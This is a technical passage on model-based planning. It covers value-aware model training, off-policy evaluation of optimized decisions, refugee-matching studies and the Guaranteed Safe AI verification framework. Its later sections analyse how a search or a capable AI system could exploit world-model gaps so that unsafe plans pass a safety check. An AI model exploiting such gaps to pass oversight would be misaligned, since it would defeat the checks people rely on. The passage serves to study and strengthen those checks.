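In a plan with many steps, the harm from a wrong prediction depends on the value of the states that follow. Let v(s) be the estimated value of continuing from state s. Value-aware model learning, which Farahmand and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains the model to predict the average value of the next state s′ instead of the state itself. One version minimizes

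(E_model[v(s′)] − E_real[v(s′)])².

Confusing two equally valuable states then costs nothing. Each record contains only one real next state, so developers usually draw one state from the model and compare the two values. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, prove that this shortcut biases models that predict probabilities. On average, the squared difference between the two sampled values is

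(E_model[v] − E_real[v])² + Var_model[v] + Var_real[v].

Training cannot change the last term, but it can reduce the middle one by making the model too certain.

Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.7 and otherwise to a state worth 0. Let p be the model's estimate of that probability, and suppose training minimizes the average squared difference between the value of a state sampled from the model and the value of the state actually reached. This average is 70 − 40p, which is lowest at p = 1. The trained model therefore values the action at 10, although its expected value is 7. If the true probability were 0.3, training would give p = 0. Actions that usually succeed thus look certain to succeed, and a search is likely to pick them.

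Voelcker and colleagues correct this by drawing several next states from the model, estimating the variance of their values and subtracting it. The minimum in the example then moves to p = 0.7. On 1,000 small random problems, the corrected objective reliably gave the most accurate values, except when the environment was almost deterministic.

They also tested seven harder tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs. There they compared the original version of value-aware learning with the objective of MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and Atari games by planning with a learned model. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) writes MuZero's objective as a sum over several predicted steps:

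Σ_k [policy error + value error + reward error].

The training loss has no term for reconstructing the board or the picture. The correction clearly helped the MuZero version on the humanoid tasks but made less difference on the dog tasks.

MuZero's objective also trains the value function v. When the model is probabilistic, this training pulls the value of one possible next state toward the value of another that occurred, so v can be wrong for individual states even if the model is perfect. Voelcker and colleagues recommend training v separately.

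### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, work out which models are interchangeable for planning. For a policy π and a function v, the Bellman update is the expected reward of one step plus the discounted value of the next state:

T_π v(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)].

Two models are value equivalent, for a set of policies and a set of functions, if they give the same update for every policy and function in the two sets. The training objective adds up the differences between the model's updates T̃ and the real ones:

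Σ_π Σ_v ‖T_π v − T̃_π v‖.

A model that matches a few functions also matches all their weighted sums. Matching them under one policy for each action is enough to match them under every policy, but matching every function requires as many independent functions as there are states. With 10 states and 4 actions, for example, the table of transition probabilities has 400 entries. If a model matches five independent functions under the four single-action policies, up to 200 entries remain free, while matching ten forces its table to equal the true one.

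This freedom helps a small model. Grimm and colleagues trained models on data from random actions in a grid of four rooms, a catching game and cart-pole. Value-equivalent models led to better policies than models trained to maximize likelihood, especially when the models had little capacity.

The guarantee does not extend beyond the chosen policies and functions, and real systems match even those only approximately. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that MuZero's model was poor at evaluating policies it had not been trained on, which limited how much planning could improve on the learned policy. MuZero still works partly because its search reduces this problem by favouring actions to which the learned policy gives high probability, where the model is more accurate.

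### Training the model and the policy together

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, give the model and the policy the same objective, a lower limit on the real return. For a single step, let p be the real probability of each next state, q the model's probability and r the reward, which must be positive. Because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms,

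log Σ p·r = log Σ q·(p/q)·r ≥ Σ q·[log r + log(p/q)].

The right-hand side is the average log reward inside the model, minus a penalty for transitions that are more likely in the model than in reality. The full version adds up such terms over many steps. A policy that scores well on the full version must also do well in reality.

Since nobody knows p, Eysenbach and colleagues train a classifier to estimate the probability C that a transition is real, and use log(C/(1 − C)) in place of log(p/q). Training repeats these steps:

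1. Generate transitions with the model and the policy.
2. Add the classifier's term to the log reward.
3. Improve the policy on this modified reward.
4. Adjust the model to produce valuable transitions that the classifier accepts as real, and retrain the classifier to tell them apart.
5. Now and then, collect new data from the real environment.

In one test, the model had to make the same predictions for every square in a 3 × 3 block, so it could not represent obstacles properly. The policy learned to avoid them because the penalty was high there. Without the penalty, it tried to go through a wall.

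The model that maximizes this limit overestimates the probability of good outcomes by design. Suppose the reward is 10 with probability 0.7 and 1 otherwise, an average of 7.3. The limit is highest when the model gives the good outcome a probability of 0.96. The penalty then cancels the overestimate exactly, and the limit equals log 7.3. Without the penalty, the model's predictions would give an expected reward of 9.6. In simulated robot tasks, the learned model predicted that a puck would move toward the gripper before the gripper touched it, and overestimated how likely a running robot was to stay upright after tripping.

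The limit holds only if the classifier is perfect. On larger tasks, the penalty discouraged exploration, so the team removed it from the policy's objective and gave up the guarantee. On three locomotion tasks, this version performed about as well as MBPO, a standard method with a likelihood-trained model, and it did better on four manipulation tasks. On a drawer-opening task, MBPO's value estimates became very large, which suggests that its policy was exploiting the model. The new method's estimates were more accurate.

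In the same study, value-aware learning did poorly on the one manipulation task where the team tried it. Voelcker and colleagues later got good results from it, but on the humanoid tasks they needed an extra term that trains the model to predict features of the next state.

### What a new objective cannot fix

A model trained for one set of decisions may fail on another. Suppose roadworks slow route A to 18 minutes. In heavy traffic, route B takes 23 minutes, so the driver should take route A. The least-squares line predicts 21 minutes for route B and now ranks the routes correctly at every traffic level. The line 1 + 8x predicts 17, so the driver takes route B and loses 5 minutes. Training had put that line's predictions on the correct side of 10 minutes, route A's time before the roadworks, but not of 18. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*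 (2025) makes the similar point that, in ordinary training, a model that fits only the data from one task is often good enough for that task, but not once the environment changes.

Training is also limited to the available models. In the example of the peak, any line with a positive slope selects t = 1 and any line with a negative slope selects t = 0. The true outcome is 0 at both ends, so the loss is 1 whichever line a decision-focused method picks. The exploitability theorem implies that nearly all imperfect models fail to rank policies perfectly.

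The data may lack the outcomes that the training objective requires. To calculate the SPO loss, a developer must know how every option would have turned out. That is realistic for roads, since other drivers use them every day. In the refugee example, each record contains the outcome at only one location, so nobody can tell which location would have been better for that person. Filling the gaps with the ridge model's predictions would reproduce its false gain. Value-aware methods need only the recorded next state, but an action that makes up 0.01% of the records gets about 0.01% of the weight in training. Real trials of the actions that the search selects would supply the missing records.

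A model can also rank choices well and still forecast badly, because multiplying every prediction by the same positive number leaves the SPO loss unchanged. In light traffic, the line 1 + 8x predicts 1 minute for a journey that takes 5. Elmachtoub and Grigas mention that a developer can combine the SPO loss with least squares to keep the predictions closer to the data.

### Variables that the reward does not need

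According to *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), value-equivalent models can ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task. This saves capacity but is a problem if someone later uses the model to check safety. Suppose a delivery robot earns reward only for speed, and two corridors are equally fast, but one is full of people. A model that treats the corridors as the same place can be value equivalent for this reward, but nobody can use its predictions to find out how often the robot will meet people.

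A model can also predict the correct expected value of an action while getting its risk wrong. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under certain continuity conditions, a deterministic model can reproduce the expected values of a random environment. If an action is equally likely to lead to a state worth 10 or an accident worth 0, the model can predict a single state worth 5. This prediction gives the correct expected value but puts the chance of an accident at zero.

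Developers can include the safety question in training by adding a function that equals 1 in accident states and 0 elsewhere to the set of functions the model must match. A value-equivalent model then gives the right probability of an accident on the next step. To give the right probability over ten steps, it must also match the functions for the chance of an accident within one step, two steps and so on up to nine, because the calculation uses each in turn. These functions depend on the policy, so a new policy may require new ones. Grimm and colleagues showed that only a perfect model of the environment matches every possible function.

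Babaeizadeh and colleagues found that one design scored higher when it had to predict more of the camera image. A developer may therefore be able to keep details that a safety check needs without losing performance. But a training objective that counts every pixel equally gives little weight to something small, such as a hand near the robot's gripper.

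## Measuring the error on the choices the search selects

Developers have to measure a model's error under the selected distribution Q to know it, whatever objective they trained the model on. The most direct way is to carry out the plans the search chooses and compare the results with the model's predictions.

### Trying out the chosen plans

A trial of this kind has five steps:

1. Fix the model, the search and all their settings.
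2. Draw situations at random from those in which people will use the system.
3. Run the search in each situation and record the predicted value of the plan it returns.
4. Carry out each plan, in reality or in a test that the developers have good reason to trust.
5. Subtract each actual value from the predicted one and average the differences.

The average difference between predicted and actual value estimates how much the model overestimates the plans the search selects. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n, where n is the number of trials. Suppose the plans from 100 trials have an average predicted value of 80 and an average actual value of 68, and the differences have a standard deviation of 20. The estimated overestimate is then 12, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 16.

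These trials include only the plans that the search chose, so they do not measure the loss. If developers let the existing policy handle a random half of the situations, they can find out whether the new system does better, but not how far its plans fall short of the best available ones.

For rare failures, a count is more useful than an average. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance that n independent trials show no failure is (1 − p)^n, which is 5% when p is about (ln 20)/n, or 3/n. So after 300 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. One failure raises this 95% upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. To show with the same confidence that failures occur less than once in a million trials, the tester would need three million trials without one.

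The trials must be independent. If the 300 trials took place in ten warehouses, and failure depends mostly on the warehouse's layout, the tester has closer to ten independent trials, and the limit on the failure rate is nearer 30% than 1%. Counting failures also doesn't limit the harm each one does. If 1% of plans each lose 10,000 points, they lower the average value by 100 points, but there is a 37% chance that 100 trials will include none of them.

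### When the result no longer applies

The measured rate applies only to the Q that produced it. Suppose the search returns the best of 1,000 random candidates, and the developers then change it so that it returns the best of 100,000. The new search can return a given plan up to 100 times as often as the old one. A failure rate of 1% could therefore rise to 100%, and the 300 successful trials no longer guarantee anything. Doubling the number of candidates can at most double the failure rate. Other changes, such as retraining the model, may have no such limit, so the developers need new trials.

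Using the results to choose between systems also invalidates the figure. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a planner in 100 trials each, and every version has a true failure rate of 3%. Each version has only a 4.8% chance of passing all its trials, but there is a 62% chance that at least one will. If the team picks that version and reports with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3%, the result is subject to the optimizer's curse even though it came from real trials instead of a model.

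The simplest remedy is to test the winner again with new trials. The team could also allow each version only a twentieth of the 5% error probability, which raises the limit from 3/n to 6/n and doubles the number of trials needed. A similar problem arises when engineers repair the cause of each failure and rerun the same situations. A perfect score then shows that the repairs work in those situations, but it does not measure the failure rate in new ones.

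### Reweighting old records

Real trials are sometimes dangerous, slow or expensive. If an earlier policy chose its actions partly at random, its records already contain some trials of the new policy's choices. Inverse probability weighting (IPW) uses only the records in which the old action happens to match the one the new policy would choose. Let Y be the recorded outcome and π the probability with which the old policy took that action. Then

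IPW estimate = (1/n) · Σ Y/π, summed over the matching records.

A case appears in this sum with probability π and has a weight of 1/π when it does, so on average it contributes the outcome of the new policy's choice. The estimate doesn't use the model, so the model's errors can't bias it.

It does depend on other conditions. The analyst must know the probabilities of the old choices, or have a record of everything that influenced both those choices and the outcomes. Every action the new policy takes must have had some chance of occurring before. One case's action must not affect another's outcome, as it might if many refugees compete for the same jobs. Finally, the policy's designers must not have used the outcomes in the evaluation records.

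The difficulty is that the IPW estimate can have high variance. In the earlier example with two locations, the historical procedure sent 1% of refugees to location A, and the ridge model falsely predicted a gain of up to about 0.20 from sending everyone with a negative trait x there. Out of 10,000 records, IPW can use only about 50 people from A, each with a weight of 100. If b = 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the estimate has a standard error of 0.10, so it could easily miss the model's mistake.

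This loss of precision depends on the chi-squared divergence, χ², between Q and the test distribution D. If outcomes are about equally variable everywhere, n records give roughly the same precision as n/(1 + χ²) direct trials. In the two-location example, 10,000 records are equivalent to about 200 trials. For a search that returns the best of 1,000 draws from D, they are equivalent to only 20. The loss is even greater for long plans. In the earlier 20-step example, only about one recording in a million would match the plan.

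An experiment with flu vaccination reminders shows both the value of IPW and this weakness. In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) used data on about 680,000 pharmacy patients, each of whom had randomly received one of 22 text messages or none. They trained a model on 70% of the patients and used it to choose the message with the best predicted outcome for each remaining patient. The model predicted a 20% increase in the vaccination rate. IPW put the increase at 3.5%, which was not statistically significant. The test group had 203,429 patients, but only about 9,000 had received the message the model chose for them.

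### Combining the records with the model

The doubly robust estimator, also called augmented IPW, starts with the model's prediction and uses the records to correct it. If U is the model's predicted outcome for the new policy's choice, then

doubly robust estimate = average U − (1/n) · Σ (U − Y)/π.

The average covers all cases, and the sum covers only the matching records. The subtracted term is an IPW estimate of the overestimate, so this method directly measures the error on the selected choices.

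Analysts call the estimator doubly robust because, in large samples, it gives the right answer if either the old probabilities or the model's predictions are correct. When the probabilities are known, even a very bad model doesn't bias the estimate, though it reduces precision. A good model makes U − Y small, so the large weights multiply smaller numbers.

However, even a perfect model can't remove the noise in the outcomes. In the two-location example, the doubly robust estimate has a standard error of about 0.08 with the faulty ridge model and 0.07 with a perfect one, compared with 0.10 for IPW.

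### How published studies measure their gains

Few researchers who report gains from optimized decisions use either method. Bastani and colleagues (2026) searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* and found 875 articles with relevant keywords. They used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, then read the remaining 111 articles in full. Of these, 55 reported an improvement from optimizing a decision with a model estimated from data, and all but two of the 55 used a model to calculate that improvement.

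In 35 of the 53 model-based papers, the model that evaluated the decision was the same one that had chosen it. The most common justification was the model's accuracy, cited by 25 papers, followed by its stability, cited by 19, and its calibration, cited by seven. Nine papers gave confidence intervals for the gain, but none accounted for the effect of the optimization.

The survey covers one journal and includes only papers whose abstracts advertise an improvement, so 53 out of 55 is not an estimate of the rate in research generally. Many of the authors also had no easy alternative. None of the 53 papers used data from a randomized trial, and without known probabilities IPW can be biased too.

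### A simulation in which no gain was possible

To find out how large a false gain can be, Bastani and colleagues simulated a programme that assigns refugees to 43 locations in the United States. They copied the distributions of ages, nationalities and other traits from a 2018 study by Bansak and colleagues, which had proposed an algorithm for this task. In the simulation, each refugee's probability of finding work was half a personal effect plus half a location effect. Every assignment filled every location, so the totals of the personal and location effects never changed, and no assignment could raise the expected employment rate.

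In each of 250 runs, the researchers used a model trained on 33,000 refugees to find the best assignment for 1,000 others. They then evaluated that assignment with the same model and with models trained on resampled versions of the training data. They repeated this for lasso regression, honest random forests and gradient boosting. Lasso is a linear method that penalizes large coefficients. Honest random forests average many decision trees, and use separate data to shape each tree and to calculate its predictions. Gradient boosting adds up many small trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it.

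| Model | False gain according to the same model | False gain according to the resampled models |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso logistic regression | Moderate | Larger |
| Honest random forests | Moderate | Mostly gone |
| Gradient-boosted trees | Around 60% | Smaller, but still large |

The 2018 study used gradient boosting, and that method's false gain of around 60% falls within the range of improvements, 22% to 75%, that two published studies of refugee matching had reported. Resampling did not help the lasso model because it was misspecified in the same way each time. Bastani and colleagues warn against ranking the three methods by these results, because the lasso and the random forests had larger biases than gradient boosting under other settings.

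IPW was right on average but varied too much to be useful. Even if the only randomness came from who went where, the estimate for 1,000 refugees and 43 locations would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points, compared with an employment rate of 34%. A false gain of 60% over that rate is about 20 points, so a single IPW estimate would often fail to rule it out.

The simulation shows that this way of evaluating a policy can produce a large estimated gain when the true gain is zero, though Bastani and colleagues note that it doesn't prove the real algorithms are ineffective.

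### The reply from the real programme

Before publishing, Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to the team behind the 2018 study. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) responded in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* by applying IPW and doubly robust estimation to real records from Global Refuge, a large American resettlement agency. They argue that the agency's assignments were close to random for refugees without ties to a particular place.

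They first evaluated the exact assignments from 2018, then new assignments for everyone who arrived in 2016. The table gives some of the estimated gains in employment, in percentage points, with 95% intervals. The actual employment rate was about 34% in both sets of records.

| Records and assignment | Model alone | IPW | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
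| Original study, small locations pooled | 12.5 | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) |
| Year 2016, everyone assigned together | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| Year 2016, assigned on arrival | 6.8 | 8.9 (−2.1 to 20.0) | 11.3 (2.5 to 20.2) |

With pooling, the algorithm treats all locations with less than 1% of the refugees as a single location, and a random draw then chooses among them. An agency could use this policy in practice, and it avoids the largest weights. Here it reduced the standard error of the doubly robust estimate only slightly, from 7.2 to 6.7 points.

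Bansak and colleagues applied three estimators to each of ten combinations of records, assignment procedure, pooling and method for estimating the old probabilities. The third estimator was a variant of the doubly robust method that replaces π with the observed share of matches at each location. All 30 estimates were positive, ranging from 1.6 to 20.7 points. Six of the 30 intervals included zero, and a seventh started at zero. The model's own estimate was higher than the standard doubly robust estimate in only three of the ten combinations, so it was not consistently too optimistic.

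Given these results, the algorithm would probably raise employment, but the size of the gain is very uncertain. The 30 estimates largely come from the same refugees, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 30 separate studies would be. Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the original results, but for the original assignments, the doubly robust interval is compatible with anything from an underestimate of 10 points to an overestimate of 18. None of the data come from refugees whom the algorithm placed.

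They suggest that regularization may have made their models' estimates conservative. If it pulls all predictions toward the average, a model can identify good matches and still underestimate how good they are. For the 2016 assignments they used a Bayesian tree method, and they note that its protection depends on a reasonable prior. But regularization can also cause overestimates. It caused the false gain in the two-location example, and the simulation used gradient-boosted trees like those of the original study. An analyst therefore can't assume that a regularized model's estimates are conservative, and still has to measure their error.

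### Choosing a policy that the records can test

IPW becomes imprecise when a policy moves far from the old one, and developers can account for this when they design the policy. Bastani and colleagues (2025) propose inference-aware policy optimization, which looks for policies with both a large predicted gain and a large expected z-score (the gain divided by the standard error of its IPW estimate).

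The method makes larger changes where it needs fewer records to confirm a gain. Following the new policy half of the time in every case would not help, because it halves both the gain and the standard error. Suppose half of all cases are type 1 and half are type 2, and in each type one action is better than the alternative by 0.1. The old policy took the better action half of the time in type 1 but only 1% of the time in type 2. With 10,000 records, and outcomes that average about zero with a standard deviation of 1, the possible policies compare as follows.

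| Always take the better action in | Expected gain | Standard error | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both types | 0.075 | 0.071 | 1.1 |
| Type 1 only | 0.025 | 0.007 | 3.5 |

The first policy is three times as good as the second, but the records would usually be insufficient to show that it is an improvement, whereas the second would normally pass a significance test. The policy with the highest expected z-score also moves type 2 about 2% of the way toward the better action, so it still chooses at random for that type.

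In the flu experiment, this method found a policy with an IPW estimate of 3.5%, about the same as for the ordinary policy, but with a statistically significant increase. The model's predictions for these policies were still far too high, so developers still need IPW. They also have to choose one policy before looking at the test outcomes. If they test many and keep one that passes, they face the same problem as the team with 20 planners.

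### Correcting the winner's result without new data

Sample splitting and fresh trials both use up data. Several methods avoid this by calculating how much selection inflates a result.

The Optimizer's Information Criterion, introduced earlier with the portfolio example, corrects the cost measured on the samples used to choose a decision. Suppose a decision x costs (x − ξ)², where ξ is random with variance σ², and the analyst has n independent samples of ξ. The best x for the samples is their mean. Its expected cost is σ²(1 − 1/n) on those samples but σ²(1 + 1/n) on new ones. The correction adds the difference, 2σ²/n. With ten samples and σ = 1, it raises the average estimate of the cost from 0.9 to 1.1.

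The criterion of Iyengar and colleagues requires only one optimization. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which repeats the optimization n times with a different sample left out each time, gave similar results in the portfolio test but took much more computation. Five-fold cross-validation takes less computation than leave-one-out, but it overestimated the cost because each decision used only 80% of the data. Unlike cross-validation, the criterion requires the analyst to know the formulas for the cost and the decision rule.

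*Inference on Winners* covers choices among a limited number of options, each with its own estimate, such as several job-training programmes. It corrects the winner's estimate by finding the true value that would make the winner's score typical of scores high enough to win. If the scores are independent and normal, the winner's score follows a normal distribution cut off below at the runner-up's score. The corrected estimate is the true value for which the observed score is the median of that distribution. The table gives this estimate for a winning score of 3 and noise with standard deviation 1.

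| Runner-up's score | Corrected estimate for the winner |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.7 |
| 2.9 | −3.8 |

The correction is very small when one option clearly wins, but it can be absurdly large when the top options are nearly tied. The hybrid version prevents this by first calculating wide intervals that cover all the options at once, then keeping the correction within them. Both versions require approximately normal estimates, and the analyst must know or be able to estimate how the errors in those estimates are correlated.

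The method in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) needs less information. It assumes only that the errors average zero and that the analyst has an upper limit on the probability of large errors. The errors may depend on each other in any way. The method builds on the standard precaution of making the intervals wide enough that all of them probably contain the true values, including the winner's. For 1,000 options with normal noise, this takes an interval of ±4.1 standard deviations, compared with ±1.96 for a single option chosen in advance. The method narrows the interval by ignoring options that had no realistic chance of winning. If ten options are tied at the top and the other 990 score 20 standard deviations lower, the interval is ±2.8, the same as if there were only ten options.

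The two methods for choosing between options require each score to be right on average before selection. The average of a series of real trials meets this condition, but a world model's score usually does not. If a model always overrates a plan by 10 points, these methods treat the 10 points as part of the plan's true value. Bastani and colleagues raise the same objection to using such corrections for policies that use a model's predictions to choose an action for each individual. A team can still run real trials of several finalists and then use these methods to correct the winner's average result.

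### Which method to use

The choice depends mainly on whether real trials are safe and on how often the records contain the actions that the search selects.

| Real trials | Data and actions | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | One finished system, any number of actions | Try out a random sample of its choices |
| Safe | A few finalists, with many trials of each | Retest the winner, or correct its result for selection |
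| Unsafe or slow | Few actions, all common in records with known probabilities | IPW or doubly robust estimation |
| Unsafe or slow | Many actions, or some that are rare in the records | Pool the actions or use inference-aware optimization, then apply IPW |
| Unnecessary | Records from which anyone can calculate the cost of every decision | Optimizer's Information Criterion or cross-validation |
| Unsafe or slow | Chosen actions missing from the records | Trials in small stages, if the first stage is safe |

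An analyst can check whether the records are sufficient for IPW before looking at the outcomes, because n/(1 + χ²) depends only on the old probabilities and the new policy's choices. If the result is 400, the standard error for a yes-or-no outcome will be roughly 2.5 percentage points or less. If it is 20, the standard error could be as high as 11 points, and IPW could detect only very large effects.

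Bastani and colleagues consider medium-sized data sets the most dangerous. The 33,000 refugees in their simulation were enough to train models that seemed accurate and well calibrated, but the 1,000 in the test group were far too few for a precise IPW estimate. In this position, it is safer to report the doubly robust estimate with its full interval, even if that interval includes zero. An analyst may be tempted to report the model's figure instead, because the one from the records is much less precise.

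Reweighting is impossible when the records do not contain the chosen actions. A team can sometimes start with a version of the plan that can do little harm, such as a robot moving slowly or a drug at a low dose, and compare predictions with results before going further. Each stage has its own Q, so success at low speed does not bound the failure rate at high speed. If even the first stage would be too dangerous, the team can't measure the error on the chosen plan and has only the model's prediction.

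## Judging a safety check that was performed against a model

When even the first trial of a plan would be too dangerous, a team can try to prove that the plan is safe in a model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of powerful AI systems should supply such guarantees, because testing alone can miss serious failures.

### World model, specification and verifier

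The check has three parts:

1. The world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. The set may contain only one distribution.
2. The safety specification gives each combination of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt.
3. The verifier calculates this number or proves a limit on it.

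The system passes if the number falls within an acceptable range, which society should ideally set through public deliberation. The definition also requires the model to include every future effect that matters to the specification.

Suppose a robot arm works near people, and the verifier proves that in the model the arm never comes within 10 cm of anyone. The proof covers every run the model allows, including runs no tester would have thought of. This is an advantage over testing, because no search can find a violation inside the model. But if the model omits brake wear, the proof does not cover an arm with worn brakes, and the real arm could hit someone even though the proof about the model is correct.

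Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10 and world models from level 0 to level 5. A trained black-box simulator is a level 1 world model, and RoboJEPA, the robot model described earlier, would belong there. At level 4, the model comes with a formal proof that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. A level 10 verifier produces a proof short enough for people to read and check, but such a proof does not make up for errors in a level 1 model.

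### How model error weakens the guarantee

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for model error. Suppose a policy satisfies the specification for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step. The policy is then safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − e)^n.

As with the overlap in the simulation lemma, the model and reality agree at all n steps with probability at least (1 − e)^n. Every run in the model is safe, so a real run that agrees with the model throughout is safe too. A real run is therefore safe with probability at least (1 − e)^n. If the proof allows a failure probability of p in the model, this bound falls to (1 − e)^n − p.

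| Largest error per step e | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.0001 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 0.00001 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

A policy with a low bound may still be safe, since many wrong predictions are harmless. If only one error in 100 could lead to harm, and the proof also covers the states that the harmless errors lead to, the bound for 1,000 steps at e = 0.01 rises from 0.004% to 90%. But the team would have to show that both conditions hold for that policy.

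### The error along the policy's own path

The bound e must hold at every step the policy may take, so a held-out test cannot supply it, just as it cannot supply the simulation lemma's δ. Suppose a model of a warehouse is exact except at one loading ramp, where it is always wrong because it leaves out the slope. Robots in the test data drove onto the ramp in one step out of 10,000, so the average test error is 0.0001. Putting this figure into the formula would give a 90% guarantee for 1,000 steps. But a policy whose route crosses the ramp even once is certain to depart from the model there, so the proof guarantees nothing about the rest of the route.

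Even the average error along the policy's own route is not a valid value for e. One wrong step in 1,000 gives an average of 0.001, for which the formula gives 37%. The correct bound for an average is weaker. The probability that model and reality first disagree at a given step is at most the expected error at that step. Adding up the steps gives

probability of safety ≥ 1 − n · ē,

where ē is the average error over the steps the policy really takes. For the ramp, this is 1 − 1,000 × 0.001 = 0, which is correct.

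Parmar defines representational risk as a model's mean total variation error over a stated deployment distribution. If that distribution is the policy's own, representational risk equals ē.

A search makes a large ē more likely. If the ramp looks like a shortcut because the model leaves out the slope, a search for fast routes will tend to choose it.

### Why a pass-or-fail check also selects for error

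A check that returns only "pass" or "fail" has no highest score to overestimate, but selection still affects it. Let g be the share of candidate plans that are really safe, s the probability that a safe plan passes, and f the probability that an unsafe plan passes. A share gs of all candidates is safe and passes, while a share (1 − g)f is unsafe and passes. By Bayes' rule,

unsafe share of passing plans = (1 − g)f / [(1 − g)f + gs].

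The table shows what happens to a million candidates if every safe plan passes and unsafe plans pass once in 1,000.

| Share of candidates that are safe | Safe plans that pass | Unsafe plans that pass | Unsafe share of passing plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 900 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 999 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1,000 | 91% |

The check is equally accurate in every row, and only the share of safe plans among the candidates changes. Planners usually submit plans that score well on the task, and if the task is demanding, few of those plans may be safe.

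These figures rest on three assumptions. First, every safe plan passes the check. If a cautious check rejects half of the safe plans, the unsafe share in the 1% row rises from 9% to 17%. Second, f is the false-pass rate among high-scoring plans. A rate measured on ordinary unsafe plans may be much lower, because one error in the model, such as the missing slope, can make a plan look both fast and safe. Third, the planner takes a random passing plan and does not learn from rejections. Learning from them could lead it toward the model's errors and so raise f.

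The number of candidates affects whether any unsafe plan gets through, although the formula does not include it. If no candidate is safe and f is 0.001, the chance that at least one passes rises from 0.1% with one candidate to 99% with 5,000 independent candidates.

An AI system that looks for gaps in the model, as the Go adversaries looked for weaknesses in KataGo, could submit only plans that exploit those gaps, and for those plans f is close to 1. Dalrymple and colleagues intend their framework for very capable systems, so a low average false-pass rate is not enough.

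False passes are common enough to matter in software testing. SWE-bench Verified uses tests to judge AI systems' fixes to real programming problems. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) reports an audit in which 7.8% of the fixes rated correct failed the developers' own tests.

A second check can help. If two checks fail independently and each passes one unsafe plan in 1,000, only one unsafe plan in a million passes both, and the unsafe share in the last row falls from 91% to 1%. But two proofs against the same model are not independent in this sense, because an error in the model affects both.

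### Putting the uncertainty into the model

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that world models will contain errors and propose several ways to deal with them. One is to replace the single model with a probability distribution over many models and calculate the probability of harm across all of them.

If this distribution is the right one given the data, the calculated probability of harm is right on average, whichever plan the search picks. This fully answers the selection argument, for the same reason that shrinkage with a correct prior does. But if every model in the distribution leaves out the slope of the ramp, the calculation leaves it out too.

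Dalrymple and colleagues also concede that exact Bayesian inference is usually intractable, and suggest approximating it with neural networks or random samples. A search for a safe plan can then exploit errors in the approximation. Suppose a plan is safe in all of 1,000 models drawn at random from the distribution. If the team drew the models after choosing the plan, it can be 95% confident that the plan is unsafe in less than 0.3% of the distribution. That confidence is not justified if the search used the same 1,000 models to find the plan.

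### Models that cover everything that can happen

Another proposal is a nondeterministic model, which gives a set of possible outcomes without assigning them probabilities. Nora Ammann explains this approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The verifier must show that the policy is safe for every outcome in the set. For example, a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which is imprecise but can still be true in every case. A model whose sets always contain the real outcome is called a sound overapproximation.

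If the check is sound and the specification is right, an unsafe plan cannot pass, because its real outcome is one of those the verifier checked. So f is zero, and the selection argument does not apply, however many plans the search tries and however cleverly it looks. The per-step error e is also zero, so the guarantee does not weaken as n grows.

However, many safe plans fail this check. Suppose each prediction of a robot arm's position is accurate to within 1 mm, and the real dynamics can enlarge a deviation by up to 20% per step. By the earlier formula for growing errors, the arm could be up to 187 mm from its predicted position after 20 steps. A plan predicted to keep the arm 150 mm away from people would therefore fail, even if the real deviation would never exceed a few millimetres. Over long plans, the sets can grow so large that no plan passes.

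Ammann gives the example of a check on whether a virus can infect people. The verifier would examine every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells, rather than simulate a human body. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus would be safe in this respect. The check would reject some useful gene therapies, because they need to enter cells.

It is harder to show that the model is sound. Soundness is a claim about every case, so no number of successful tests can prove it. A team might widen the model's sets until they contain 99.9% of the held-out outcomes, but the 0.1% miss rate is still an average under the test distribution D, and a search can concentrate on the outcomes the sets miss. Soundness has to come from knowledge of the system, such as a motor's maximum torque, or from control over the environment, such as a fence that keeps people out.

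### Limited specifications and run-time monitoring

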